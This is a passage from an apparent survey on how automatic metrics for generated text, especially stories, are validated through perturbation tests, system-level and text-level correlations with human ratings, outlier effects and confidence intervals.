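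*MemWM* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Its task, predicting what happens next in simulated households, science labs and web shops, is far from creative writing, but the test is well controlled. Word F1 still averaged 0.925 after objects, locations or other entities were swapped, and 0.934 after prices, numbers and similar details were changed. Exact match, which scores an identical text 1 and anything else 0, gave every harmless paraphrase 0.

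### When the intact text is its own reference

Exact match also exposes a flaw in the simplest version of these tests. Suppose a researcher takes a human story $r$, makes a damaged copy $d(r)$, and scores both against $r$. For any metric that gives its highest score to identical texts,

$$\text{sim}(r, r) = 1 \ \ge\ \text{sim}(d(r), r)$$

When the intact story is itself the reference, it can't score lower than a damaged copy. At worst the two tie, which happens when the metric doesn't detect the change, as with single-word overlap and shuffled sentences. Exact match would pass every test of this kind, though it is useless for judging stories. A high pass rate shows only that the metric detects changes, and a harmless change would have lowered the score too.

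Guan and colleagues left reference-based metrics out of their tests with damaged stories. They called such a comparison meaningless because the reference for the good story would be the story itself.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, avoided the problem by using two human texts for the same input, one as the reference and the other in place of a system's output. They damaged only the second. A metric fails the test if the damaged texts don't score lower on average than the intact ones. The intact text has no automatic advantage because neither version is identical to the reference.

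Most metrics passed most of He and colleagues' tests, but ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all failed when the end of a summary was cut off. BERTScore's precision rose as more of the summary disappeared, which cancelled the fall in recall. He and colleagues suspect that summaries of the same news article resemble each other most at the beginning, so a cut removes the part that matches worst. Every metric passed on translations of single sentences, but the two human versions there differed by only a few words, which again brings the test close to self-reference.

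With stories, by contrast, two human texts for the same prompt may share so little wording that even the intact one scores near the bottom, so damaging it can barely lower its score. The sentence about Mara and her missing son scored 0 against the reference about the old man and his dog, and it would score 0 with its words in any order. A fair test of this kind is therefore very hard for an overlap metric to pass in open-ended writing.

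For open-ended text, He and colleagues tested MAUVE instead, a metric that compares a whole collection of texts with a collection of human ones and doesn't pair them by prompt. They took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones. MAUVE represents each paragraph by a language model's vector for its last token, and the result depended heavily on the choice of model:

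| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

By default, MAUVE represents a text by GPT-2's vector for the last token. That vector mostly reflects the words just before it, so gibberish in the opening line had almost no effect on the score. The RoBERTa version reacted to errors anywhere in the text, but ten bad tokens lowered its score to 0.04, which leaves little room to score worse texts lower. Both versions failed the test in which He and colleagues switched sentences around.

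A validation test can also favour a metric that uses no reference. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring creativity in short Persian literary texts, measures quality with perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under a language model. It divides the average perplexity of shuffled and shortened copies of a sentence by the perplexity of the sentence itself. In the validation test, the quality score falls steadily as more of the words are shuffled. This result was almost guaranteed, because the score already depends on a comparison with shuffled copies.

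Metrics without references can also fail in ways that overlap metrics don't. He et al. joined random picks from the ten most frequent four-word sequences in Wikipedia text, and GPT-2 assigned the result a far better perplexity than real paragraphs. They also tested UniEval, a model that scores a summary by answering yes-or-no questions about it. In place of a summary, they submitted a sentence saying that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval gave this sentence 0.905, against 0.864 for the human summaries. ROUGE-L gave it 0.126, against 0.286, because the sentence shared few words with the references.

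### Sensitivity and stability

Ryan and colleagues test metrics on both damaged texts and harmlessly edited ones. They measure sensitivity, the share of damaged texts whose scores fall, and stability, which is one minus the average change in score after a harmless edit. Both measures draw on the older idea of convergent and discriminant validity. A language model proposes ways to spoil the outputs for the task at hand and applies them. The harmless versions come from a fixed list of edits, such as rephrasing, reordering and swapping in synonyms. This makes the test easy to set up for a new task, but the labels are correct only if the edits have the intended effect. Reordering the items in a travel plan may be harmless, for example, but reordering the events in a story usually isn't.

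Ryan and colleagues ran the test on their own metrics, which combine existing metrics with LLM judges written for the task. On sentence simplification, chatbot answers and travel plans, these metrics scored the spoiled version lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were also more stable than a random baseline on all three tasks.

Neither stability nor sensitivity means much alone. Guan and colleagues point out that a metric that gives every text the same score is perfectly robust but useless for evaluation. It would have a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while exact match against the original would have the reverse.

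Sensitivity and stability can mislead even when considered together, because sensitivity counts any drop in score and ignores its size. For example, a metric that deducts 0.01 for a reversed meaning and 0.05 for a synonym has a sensitivity of 1 and a stability of 0.95, yet it ranks every reversed text above the reworded one. Comparing the damaged version directly with the harmless one would reveal this. It would also avoid the self-reference flaw, since both versions differ from the original.

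### From constructed errors to real ones

Krishna and colleagues' experiment is enough to refute the claim that an answer with a higher ROUGE-L must be a better answer. But real systems rarely answer by repeating the question five times, and a metric could fail on such texts while still ranking ordinary ones sensibly. Passing controlled tests doesn't show that a metric ranks ordinary texts well, either. BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, yet metrics based on language models agree better with human ratings of translations, even though several of them failed some of the tests. He and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors don't cover real ones well.

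Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether the metrics that best track deliberate damage to a text also best track human ratings. They had language models rewrite references at six levels of damage, from a faithful paraphrase (level 0) to a fluent but entirely false text (level 5). For each of 28 variants of seven metrics, they calculated how well the scores followed the damage levels and, separately, human ratings of real outputs.

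For questions about local facts in Czech and Slovak, the two orderings often agreed closely, with rank correlations above 0.9 in several set-ups, but the damage test could still be badly wrong about how well a single metric works. On the Czech answers, BLEU correlated at 0.34 with human ratings but at only −0.30 to 0.03 with the damage levels, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage. A likely reason is that the lightest damage was a paraphrase, which changes many words, while a serious factual error can change just one. Real wrong answers probably differ from the reference in more than one word, so BLEU does better on them than the artificial test suggests.

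On news summaries, the agreement between the two orderings depended on which model had written the damaged texts. It was 0.83 in one set-up with Qwen 3 and 0.04 in one with Llama 3.3. Eigler and colleagues did not include stories or essays. Defining level 3 damage would be harder there, since a story has no correct answer to depart from.

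## How a metric's ranking of systems is compared with a human ranking

Tests with artificial errors do not show how a metric scores the texts that systems actually write, so researchers also compare its scores with human ratings of such texts. They usually compare systems rather than single texts, because developers mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better, and they report the result as one number, the system-level correlation.

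### The procedure

1. Researchers choose $N$ systems.
2. Each system writes one text for each of the same $M$ prompts.
3. People rate the texts, and the metric scores them.
4. The researchers average each system's human ratings and, separately, its metric scores.
5. They calculate one coefficient from the $N$ pairs of averages.

If $x_{ij}$ is the metric score of system $i$'s text for prompt $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is its human rating, then

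$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}, \qquad z_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij}, \qquad r_{\text{sys}} = \text{corr}\big((x_1,\dots,x_N),\,(z_1,\dots,z_N)\big)$$

BLEU is a partial exception, since it usually adds up matches over all the texts before dividing.

Choices at each step can change the result. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) had people rate competing translation systems on the same sentences, so no system could benefit from an easier set. Each rater also saw the same number of sentences from each system, so a strict rater lowered all the systems' averages alike.

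A metric's agreement with human raters also depends on whether the raters see the reference. For news summaries, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that metrics generally agreed better with raters who judged against a reference, and that some correlations were negative when the raters had none. The raters who judged stories for Chhun and colleagues also saw the reference, which may have raised the metrics' correlations slightly.

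The correlation with a human ranking can depend on how the scores for individual answers are combined. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 chatbots with LLM judges and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers to one set of prompts, ranking the chatbots by average score gave a rank correlation of only 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the researchers converted the same scores into wins and losses on each prompt and estimated each chatbot's strength from those. The judge had given most answers nearly the same score, so the averages barely differed, but the small differences within a prompt were still informative.

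### Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the $N$ points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\ \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ are the means over all systems. The value is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. It depends on the size of the differences between systems, so a system far from the others has a large influence.

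Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks instead of scores. If no two systems tie and $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ looks at pairs of systems. Of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, let $C$ be the number that the metric orders as people do and $D$ the number that it orders the other way. Without ties,

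$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Most recent studies use a version called $\tau_b$, which adjusts for ties. With $T_x$ pairs tied only in the metric's scores and $T_z$ tied only in the human ratings, it is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_z)}}$$

Pairwise accuracy is simply the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do. When there are no ties, $C + D$ is the total number of pairs, so

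$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.54 therefore means that the metric and the raters order 77% of the pairs the same way. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so the metric would put about ten pairs in the wrong order. Guessing would give a $\tau$ of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds.

Translation researchers have changed their preferred coefficient more than once. The annual WMT contest began with Spearman's $\rho$ and switched to Pearson's $r$ in 2014. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), it switched because many systems have almost equal scores, and rank correlations heavily penalize a metric for ordering those systems differently from the human ranking.

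Kocmi and colleagues argued for pairwise accuracy because developers need to know which of two systems is better. Researchers can also pool pairwise results from many languages, even if a metric's scores run higher in one language than in another. Kocmi and colleagues collected 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 translation systems and compared 3,344 pairs. BLEU ordered 74.6% of the pairs as people did, and COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, ordered 83.4% as people did. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) later used pairwise accuracy to study how large a difference in score has to be before people notice a difference in quality.

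### One bad system can produce a high correlation

Suppose four story systems have the following averages, with people rating stories from 1 to 5.

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.22 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.21 |
| D | 2.7 | 0.19 |

The metric ranks the best system last and the worst first, and it orders only one of the six pairs correctly (B and C). The researchers then add system E, an old model that produces near-gibberish, with an average human rating of 1.2 and a metric score of 0.05.

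| Coefficient | A to D | A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | −0.80 | 0.95 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | −0.67 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 17% | 50% |

Adding system E moves Pearson's $r$ from strongly negative to almost perfect, even though the metric still ranks the four usable systems nearly backwards. E is so far below the others on both scales that it alone contributes 82% of the sum in the numerator of $r$. Kendall's $\tau$ also rises, because E adds four pairs that are easy to rank correctly, but it is less affected because it depends only on the order of the systems and not on the distances between them.

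In real data, a few very bad systems can inflate the correlation between a metric and human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn re-analysed the results of the 2019 WMT contest, in which people had rated translations from 0 to 100, typically with 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. Most language pairs had between 10 and 15 systems, but English to German had 22, two of them much worse than the rest. With all 22 systems, a metric called YiSi-2, which compares a translation with its source sentence, had an $r$ of 0.92. Without the two worst systems, $r$ fell to −0.01. The correlation had come entirely from those two systems, which were obviously bad even without a metric.

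Without the outliers, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81 for English to German and from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh. Removing them also made differences between metrics clearer. For English to German, ESIM, a trained metric, had a correlation of 0.99 with all the systems, close to BLEU's 0.97, but without the outliers it had 0.93, compared with 0.81 for BLEU.

Outliers can lower a metric's correlation with human judgments as well as raise it. In the Gujarati-to-English data, most metrics scored one bad system too high, and leaving it out raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Reporting only the higher figure would have hidden that error, so a study should report the correlation both with and without outliers.

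To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues used a rule that looks only at the human ratings, because a system with an odd metric score might be evidence of a metric's error. They take the distance of each system from the median rating and divide it by a robust measure of spread:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,|z_i - \text{median}(z)|, \qquad \text{distance}_i = \frac{z_i - \text{median}(z)}{\text{MAD}}$$

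They drop a system if it is more than 2.5 MADs above or below the median. In the story example, the median rating is 2.5 and the MAD is about 0.15, so system E is almost nine MADs below the median. The usual rule, which divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation, would give E a value of only −1.8 and keep it, because E itself pulls down the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

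In story research, the human writer can score far above every system. Raters put HANNA's human stories a full point above the best system's, and because those stories serve as the references, they also get perfect metric scores. Counting the human writer as another system would therefore add a distant point with high scores on both measures, which could inflate the correlation even if the metric ranked the machine stories badly. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) excluded human texts from its study of short factual descriptions for this reason.

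### Why averages can agree when single texts don't

A text-level correlation skips the averaging and compares scores for individual texts. There are several ways to do this. The simplest pools all $N \times M$ texts into one list. Another calculates a correlation over the systems separately for each prompt and averages the results, which asks whether the metric can pick the best of several texts written for the same prompt:

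$$r_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{corr}\big((x_{1j},\dots,x_{Nj}),\,(z_{1j},\dots,z_{Nj})\big)$$

A third comparison tests whether the metric scores each system's better texts higher than that same system's worse ones. Papers sometimes call any of these "the correlation with human judgment", although their results can be very different.

System-level correlations are usually much higher, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that the true differences between systems have variance $b$, while texts by the same system vary around its average with variance $w$. For simplicity, let $b$ and $w$ be the same for the metric and for people, after rescaling. Let the systems' true averages on the two scales correlate at $\rho_b$. Finally, suppose that the metric cannot tell a system's good texts from its bad ones at all, so that within a system its scores and the human ratings are unrelated.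 The two correlations are then approximately

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \rho_b\,\frac{b}{b+w}, \qquad r_{\text{sys}} = \rho_b\,\frac{b}{b+w/M}$$

With $\rho_b = 0.9$, $b = 1$ and $w = 9$, the correlation over single texts is 0.09. Averaging over $M = 100$ prompts shrinks the variation within systems from 9 to 0.09, which raises the system-level correlation to 0.83. With 10 prompts it would be 0.47. The same metric ranks the systems well when averaged over 100 prompts but is still useless for choosing between two drafts by the same system.

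Averaging a system's scores across prompts removes only errors that differ from text to text, so a metric's bias against long or unusual stories remains however many prompts there are.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu et al., 2024) measured these correlations on 30 sets of human ratings of stories, dialogue, summaries, translations and descriptions of data. The averages show the same pattern as the model.

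| Metric | Between systems | All texts pooled | Within one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The last column is a little unfair to the reference-based metrics because it compares texts written for different prompts, and some references are easier to match than others. Even so, on these data BLEU correlates moderately with human judgment across systems but fails to sort one system's texts by quality.

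LLM judges also benefit from averaging. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 pairwise comparisons between nine systems and compared their decisions with human votes. The median judge's agreement with the votes was only 0.217 by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Yet two judges ranked the nine systems almost as people did, with a $\tau$ of 0.889, or 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order. Two others had 0.667 and one had 0.167. All five results were consistent with a model in which a judge's disagreements are random, but also with some systematic disagreement, and a ranking of only nine systems is too short to distinguish the two.

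Text-level results therefore don't reliably show how well a metric ranks systems. In the chatbot study, Gao and colleagues ranked 12 LLM judges twice, first by how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred and then by how well it ranked whole systems. The two rankings of the judges differed substantially even when they were based on the same human ratings.

Statistical significance is another source of confusion. It depends on the number of data points, so a significant correlation can be weaker than one that isn't significant. Shimorina analysed the same outputs of nine systems for 223 inputs at both levels. Over the roughly 2,000 single texts, every correlation between a metric and human ratings was significant, with values from 0.49 to 0.73. Over the nine systems, only METEOR's correlation with ratings of whether the text conveyed the right facts was significant.

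### How uncertain a correlation over ten systems is

A study with a thousand stories and ten systems has only ten points for its system-level correlation. The standard way to express the resulting uncertainty is Fisher's interval. It stretches the scale of $r$ so that the random error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back:

$$\tanh\left(\text{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right)$$

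For $r = 0.6$ and $N = 10$, arctanh(0.6) is 0.693 and the margin is 0.741. The limits on the stretched scale are −0.048 and 1.434, which correspond to correlations of −0.05 and 0.89. The table shows the interval around 0.6 for other numbers of systems.

| Systems | 95% interval around $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

HANNA covers ten story systems, and Guan and colleagues' story data covers five. With only five systems, even a correlation of $r = 0.9$ between metric and human scores would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

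The formula also assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution and that the systems are a random sample of those to which the conclusion should apply. The systems are hardly ever a random sample, because researchers use the ones they can get, which may be several versions of one model. The next generation of systems may write quite differently, and the interval doesn't account for that risk.

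Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found that metric scores and human ratings of summaries were generally not normally distributed, so they replaced the formula for the confidence interval with bootstrapping. They draw $N$ systems at random from the $N$ in the study, with repeats allowed, and $M$ articles in the same way, then recalculate the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the confidence interval.

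Researchers compared three ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the correlation between metric and human scores: resampling only the systems, only the articles, or both. They split the data in half, calculated an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. Depending on the dataset, it did so 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only articles, 76% to 81% when they resampled only systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. They aimed for 95%, but the second half has random error of its own, so a correct interval would contain its correlation only about 83% of the time. The intervals from resampling both may therefore be somewhat too wide. Those from resampling only articles are clearly too narrow, and more of the uncertainty comes from the choice of systems than from the choice of articles.

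For ROUGE-2 on news summaries by 16 systems, the interval for Kendall's $\tau$ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues think the true value is unlikely to be near either end. On an older dataset with 58 systems, the interval was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

Wide intervals also make it hard to explain why results differ between studies. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues report a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.32 for BERTScore on summaries of scientific papers and 0.91 on summaries of government reports. Each dataset has 12 systems and 18 documents. The usual intervals around these values, about −0.33 to 0.76 and 0.64 to 0.98, overlap, so much of the gap might be due to chance rather than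 to the type of document.

When two metrics are compared, their confidence intervals can overlap even if one is reliably better, because both metrics scored the same texts and share much of their random error. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores for a random half of the texts, and recalculates the difference between their correlations. If random swaps often produce a difference as large as the original, the original is not significant. In their data on summaries, BERTScore and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions about the reference, beat ROUGE in some settings, but no other metric did so consistently.

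In their 2024 comparison of correlation measures, Gao and colleagues checked how stable a ranking of metrics is. They split the prompts into random halves, ranked 32 metrics on each half and calculated $\tau$ between the two rankings. When they ranked the metrics by system-level Spearman or Kendall correlation, $\tau$ averaged only 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs of metrics were ordered differently in the two halves. The average was 0.70 for system-level Pearson correlation and 0.77 for Pearson correlation over all texts. The latter gave the most stable ranking, but it mixes a metric's ability to rank systems with its ability to judge single texts.

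### Scoring every text, and comparing close systems

Part of the uncertainty is easy to remove, because a metric can score thousands of texts per system even when people have rated only 100. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) averaged the metric scores over all 11,490 articles in a test set instead of the 100 that people had judged. This reduced the variance of the metrics' averages by about 99% and narrowed the intervals for the correlations by 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other.

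The human ratings then became the main source of random error, and computing more metric scores can't reduce the error from those ratings. Two random sets of 100 rated articles produced human rankings that agreed with a $\tau$ of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

A second change in the same study, comparing only systems with similar scores, had a greater effect on the conclusions. The systems in these studies usually span several years of progress, so many pairs are easy to rank, whereas a developer normally compares a new system with one that is almost as good. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found an average claimed improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, so they recalculated Kendall's $\tau$ using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most that much. ROUGE-1's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on one dataset and from 0.73 to 0.0 on the other. BERTScore's fell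 from 0.77 to 0.42 on the first dataset when they kept only the closest 20% of pairs.

Few pairs of systems score this close together, though. The first dataset has 16 systems and so 120 pairs, of which about 24 are within half a ROUGE point. For those 24, a $\tau$ of 0.08 means roughly 13 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. People may also be unable to tell some of these systems apart, in which case the "wrong" order is not an error in the metric.

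Kocmi and colleagues had enough pairs to separate these explanations. They ran a statistical test on the human ratings to find the pairs where people could tell which system was better. The table shows pairwise accuracy for translation.

| Pairs of systems | Number | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 74.6% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Human difference significant (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 96.5% |
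| Very clear difference (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Significant, but not very clear | 541 | 74.3% | 81.0% | 90.6% |

Much of the apparent error over all pairs came from systems that people could not tell apart either. But in the last row, where people did see a difference, BLEU still got a quarter of the pairs wrong. COMET got fewer than one in ten wrong, so the difficulty of the pairs doesn't fully explain BLEU's errors.

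Mathur and colleagues compared differences in BLEU with human judgments for 1,362 pairs of translation systems. When the difference in BLEU was significant but no more than three points (out of 100), people found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When it was between three and five points, people still judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, people preferred one of the systems in half of the cases. Developers who rely on BLEU will therefore keep some useless changes and discard some good ones.

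A separate correlation for each group of strong systems is unstable because each group has so few systems. For German to English, BLEU's $r$ was about 1 over the systems that people ranked second to fifth and about −1 over the top four, even though the two groups have three systems in common.

### Errors in the human ranking

All these comparisons treat the human ranking as correct. At the 2020 WMT contest, human raters and most of the metrics disagreed about two translation systems. When the organizers repeated the human evaluation, the result agreed with the metrics. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), Wei and Jia offer a statistical explanation.

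A system's true quality can be defined as the average rating it would get from infinitely many human judgments. A human evaluation is then unbiased, but it has high variance when the number of ratings is limited. Suppose two story systems truly differ by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent ratings per system, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, and the human ranking will be wrong about 24% of the time. With 1,000 ratings per system, it will be wrong about 1% of the time.

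A metric's ranking has little variance, because the metric can score many texts, but it may be biased. If the metric consistently scores the worse system higher, scoring more texts only makes the wrong ranking more consistent.

Wei and Jia split the share of pairs of systems that a metric misorders into three parts: noise in the human labels, the metric's bias, and variance from a limited set of texts. Bias is the share of pairs that the metric would misorder even with unlimited texts and perfect human labels. They estimated the parts by resampling 1,324 pairs of systems for translation into English and 136 pairs for news summaries.

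| Metric and task | Misordered | Label noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, translation | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| BERTScore, translation | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| ROUGE-4, summaries | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| BERTScore, summaries | 33.0 | −0.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |

Negative values are possible because a random error sometimes turns a wrong order into the right one. Bias dominates in every row, even though the human labels are wrong for about 5% of pairs. People mostly misorder systems that are nearly equal, and a metric is close to guessing on those pairs anyway, so wrong labels help it about as often as they hurt it.

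For translation, BERTScore has such low bias that a human evaluation needs about 600 ratings per system to order systems as accurately. Most human evaluations collect too few judgments to detect small differences between systems. Even raters who always gave each translation its correct score would need to make at least 10,000 judgments to detect a difference of one point out of 100 with about 90% accuracy.

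### What carries over to stories

Most of this evidence comes from translations and summaries, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of text. An outlier inflates Pearson's $r$ among story systems just as it does among translation systems, and a correlation computed from ten systems has the same wide confidence interval. Story researchers can also score extra texts with little effort, because forums such as r/WritingPrompts supply prompts with human stories to serve as references.

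Close systems are also hard to rank in open-ended chat. Gao and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.9 between their best LLM judges and Chatbot Arena, but agreement dropped sharply when they kept only chatbots with similar Arena ratings. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, $\tau$ fell by 25 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect) for pairs up to about 40 rating points apart. They had already excluded pairs whose human ratings were too uncertain to separate. These judges use no reference, so the result doesn't directly test BLEU, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to overlap metrics or translation.

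The accuracy figures don't carry over from one kind of text to another. BERTScore's bias was about four times as high for summaries as for translations, although the summary data had far fewer systems and the exact ratio is uncertain. A good story can differ from its reference even more than a good summary can, so it would be unsafe to assume that BERTScore can replace 600 human ratings of stories.

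The definition of true quality is also harder to accept for stories. Wei and Jia point out that even the ranking of translation systems changes when raters are asked to judge grammar instead of meaning, or when professional linguists replace crowdworkers. If one group of readers wants surprise and another wants a coherent plot, infinitely many ratings from each group would give two precise but different rankings of the same systems. A metric could correlate well with one ranking and poorly with the other.

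## Studies that correlate scores with ratings of individual texts

A program that keeps the best of ten drafts, or filters stories for a training set, needs a metric that separates good texts from bad ones, and a system's average score can't do this. In the 30 sets of ratings that Gao and colleagues compared, BLEU's correlation with the ratings over all single texts averaged 0.21, but those sets included translations, summaries and other tasks as well as stories. In two early studies of stories alone, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.12.

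### UNION and the first tests on stories

In an example from *UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020), BLEU and MoverScore both score a machine-written story that doesn't make sense above one that does. Each story begins with Jack at a bar. In the human version, he finds a phone on the floor and returns it. In the machine version that makes sense, he drinks too much, passes out and wakes to find that he has lost over a hundred dollars. In the other, the bartender tells him it is time to leave, he starts drinking, and the police come while he is on his way home. The police story scores 0.20 on BLEU, against 0.14 for the sensible one, and 0.35 on MoverScore, against 0.27.

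UNION, the metric they built in response, does not use a reference text. They made damaged copies of human-written stories by repeating phrases or sentences, replacing words or sentences, changing the order, and adding or removing "not". They then trained a BERT model to tell the originals from the copies and to restore the original text. A story's score is the model's estimate of the probability that it is an undamaged human-written story.

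The UNION paper tested its metric on 400 five-sentence stories and 200 stories of about 200 words, all generated by models from the era of GPT-2 (2019). Seven people judged whether each story was reasonable, and the share who said yes became its rating. UNION's correlation with these ratings was 0.37 on both sets, while BLEU's was 0.03 on the short stories and 0.12 on the longer ones. But only 19 of the 400 short stories counted as reasonable, so the test mostly measured how well the metrics distinguished among bad stories.

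### OpenMEVA

A year later, Guan and colleagues published a larger set of ratings as part of OpenMEVA. Five generators, the best of which were versions of GPT-2, each continued 200 opening sentences of five-sentence stories and wrote stories for 200 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Half of the resulting 2,000 stories were about 40 tokens long and half about 230. Each story received five ratings on a scale of one to five from paid online workers, who were told to take off points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes.

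The table gives Pearson correlations over individual stories for both studies. BLEURT compares a text with a reference, but it was also trained on human ratings of stories. Perplexity is computed with GPT-2, and its sign is reversed so that a higher value should mean a better story.

| Metric | Short, 2020 | Longer, 2020 | Short, OpenMEVA | Longer, OpenMEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
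| ROUGE-L | – | – | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| MoverScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore (F1) | – | – | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| BLEURT | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Perplexity | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| UNION | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

These correlations are much more precise than those computed over ten systems. With 1,000 stories, the usual 95% confidence interval around BLEU's correlation of −0.02 runs from about −0.09 to 0.04. The stories share 200 prompts, so the true interval is probably a little wider. BERTScore's correlation of 0.13 is statistically significant, but its scores account for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. UNION's scores, with a correlation of 0.41, account for 17%.

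BLEU's correlations are low even though the stories from all five generators were pooled, which raises a metric's correlation if it scores the better generators higher.

Perplexity's correlation with human ratings of longer stories was −0.07 in Guan and Huang's study and 0.30 in OpenMEVA. Guan and Huang attribute their result to repetition, which language models predict easily and people dislike. OpenMEVA used stories generated with a sampling method chosen to reduce repetition. Differences in the generators' faults probably explain much of the change. If so, a correlation measured on one generation of systems may not hold for the next.

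#### Sets of stories sorted by rating

Guan and colleagues also asked whether a better average score means better stories. They sorted each collection of 1,000 stories by human rating and took 80 overlapping sets of 200, each starting ten places further down the list than the last. They averaged the ratings and the metric scores in each set and compared all 6,400 pairs of sets.

When two sets of stories differed significantly on a metric, their human ratings usually differed significantly in the same direction. Small differences were less reliable. A set could have a slightly higher BERTScore but a significantly lower human rating, so a developer who relied on a small gain in BERTScore could end up with worse stories. Perplexity and UNION followed the ratings more closely.

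The number of pairs makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because neighbouring sets share 190 of their 200 stories, and 1,000 stories can fill only five sets that don't overlap. Each set also contains stories with similar ratings, whereas a real system writes some good stories and some bad ones. The analysis tests whether a metric's average rises with quality, which is easier than ranking systems of similar quality.

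#### How OpenMEVA selected its raters

Workers saw seven stories for each prompt: the five machine stories, the human one and a deliberately damaged one. Guan and colleagues rejected all of a worker's ratings for a prompt if the worker gave the human story fewer than four points or the damaged story more than two. This removed 38.7% of the assignments for short stories and 75.4% for longer ones.

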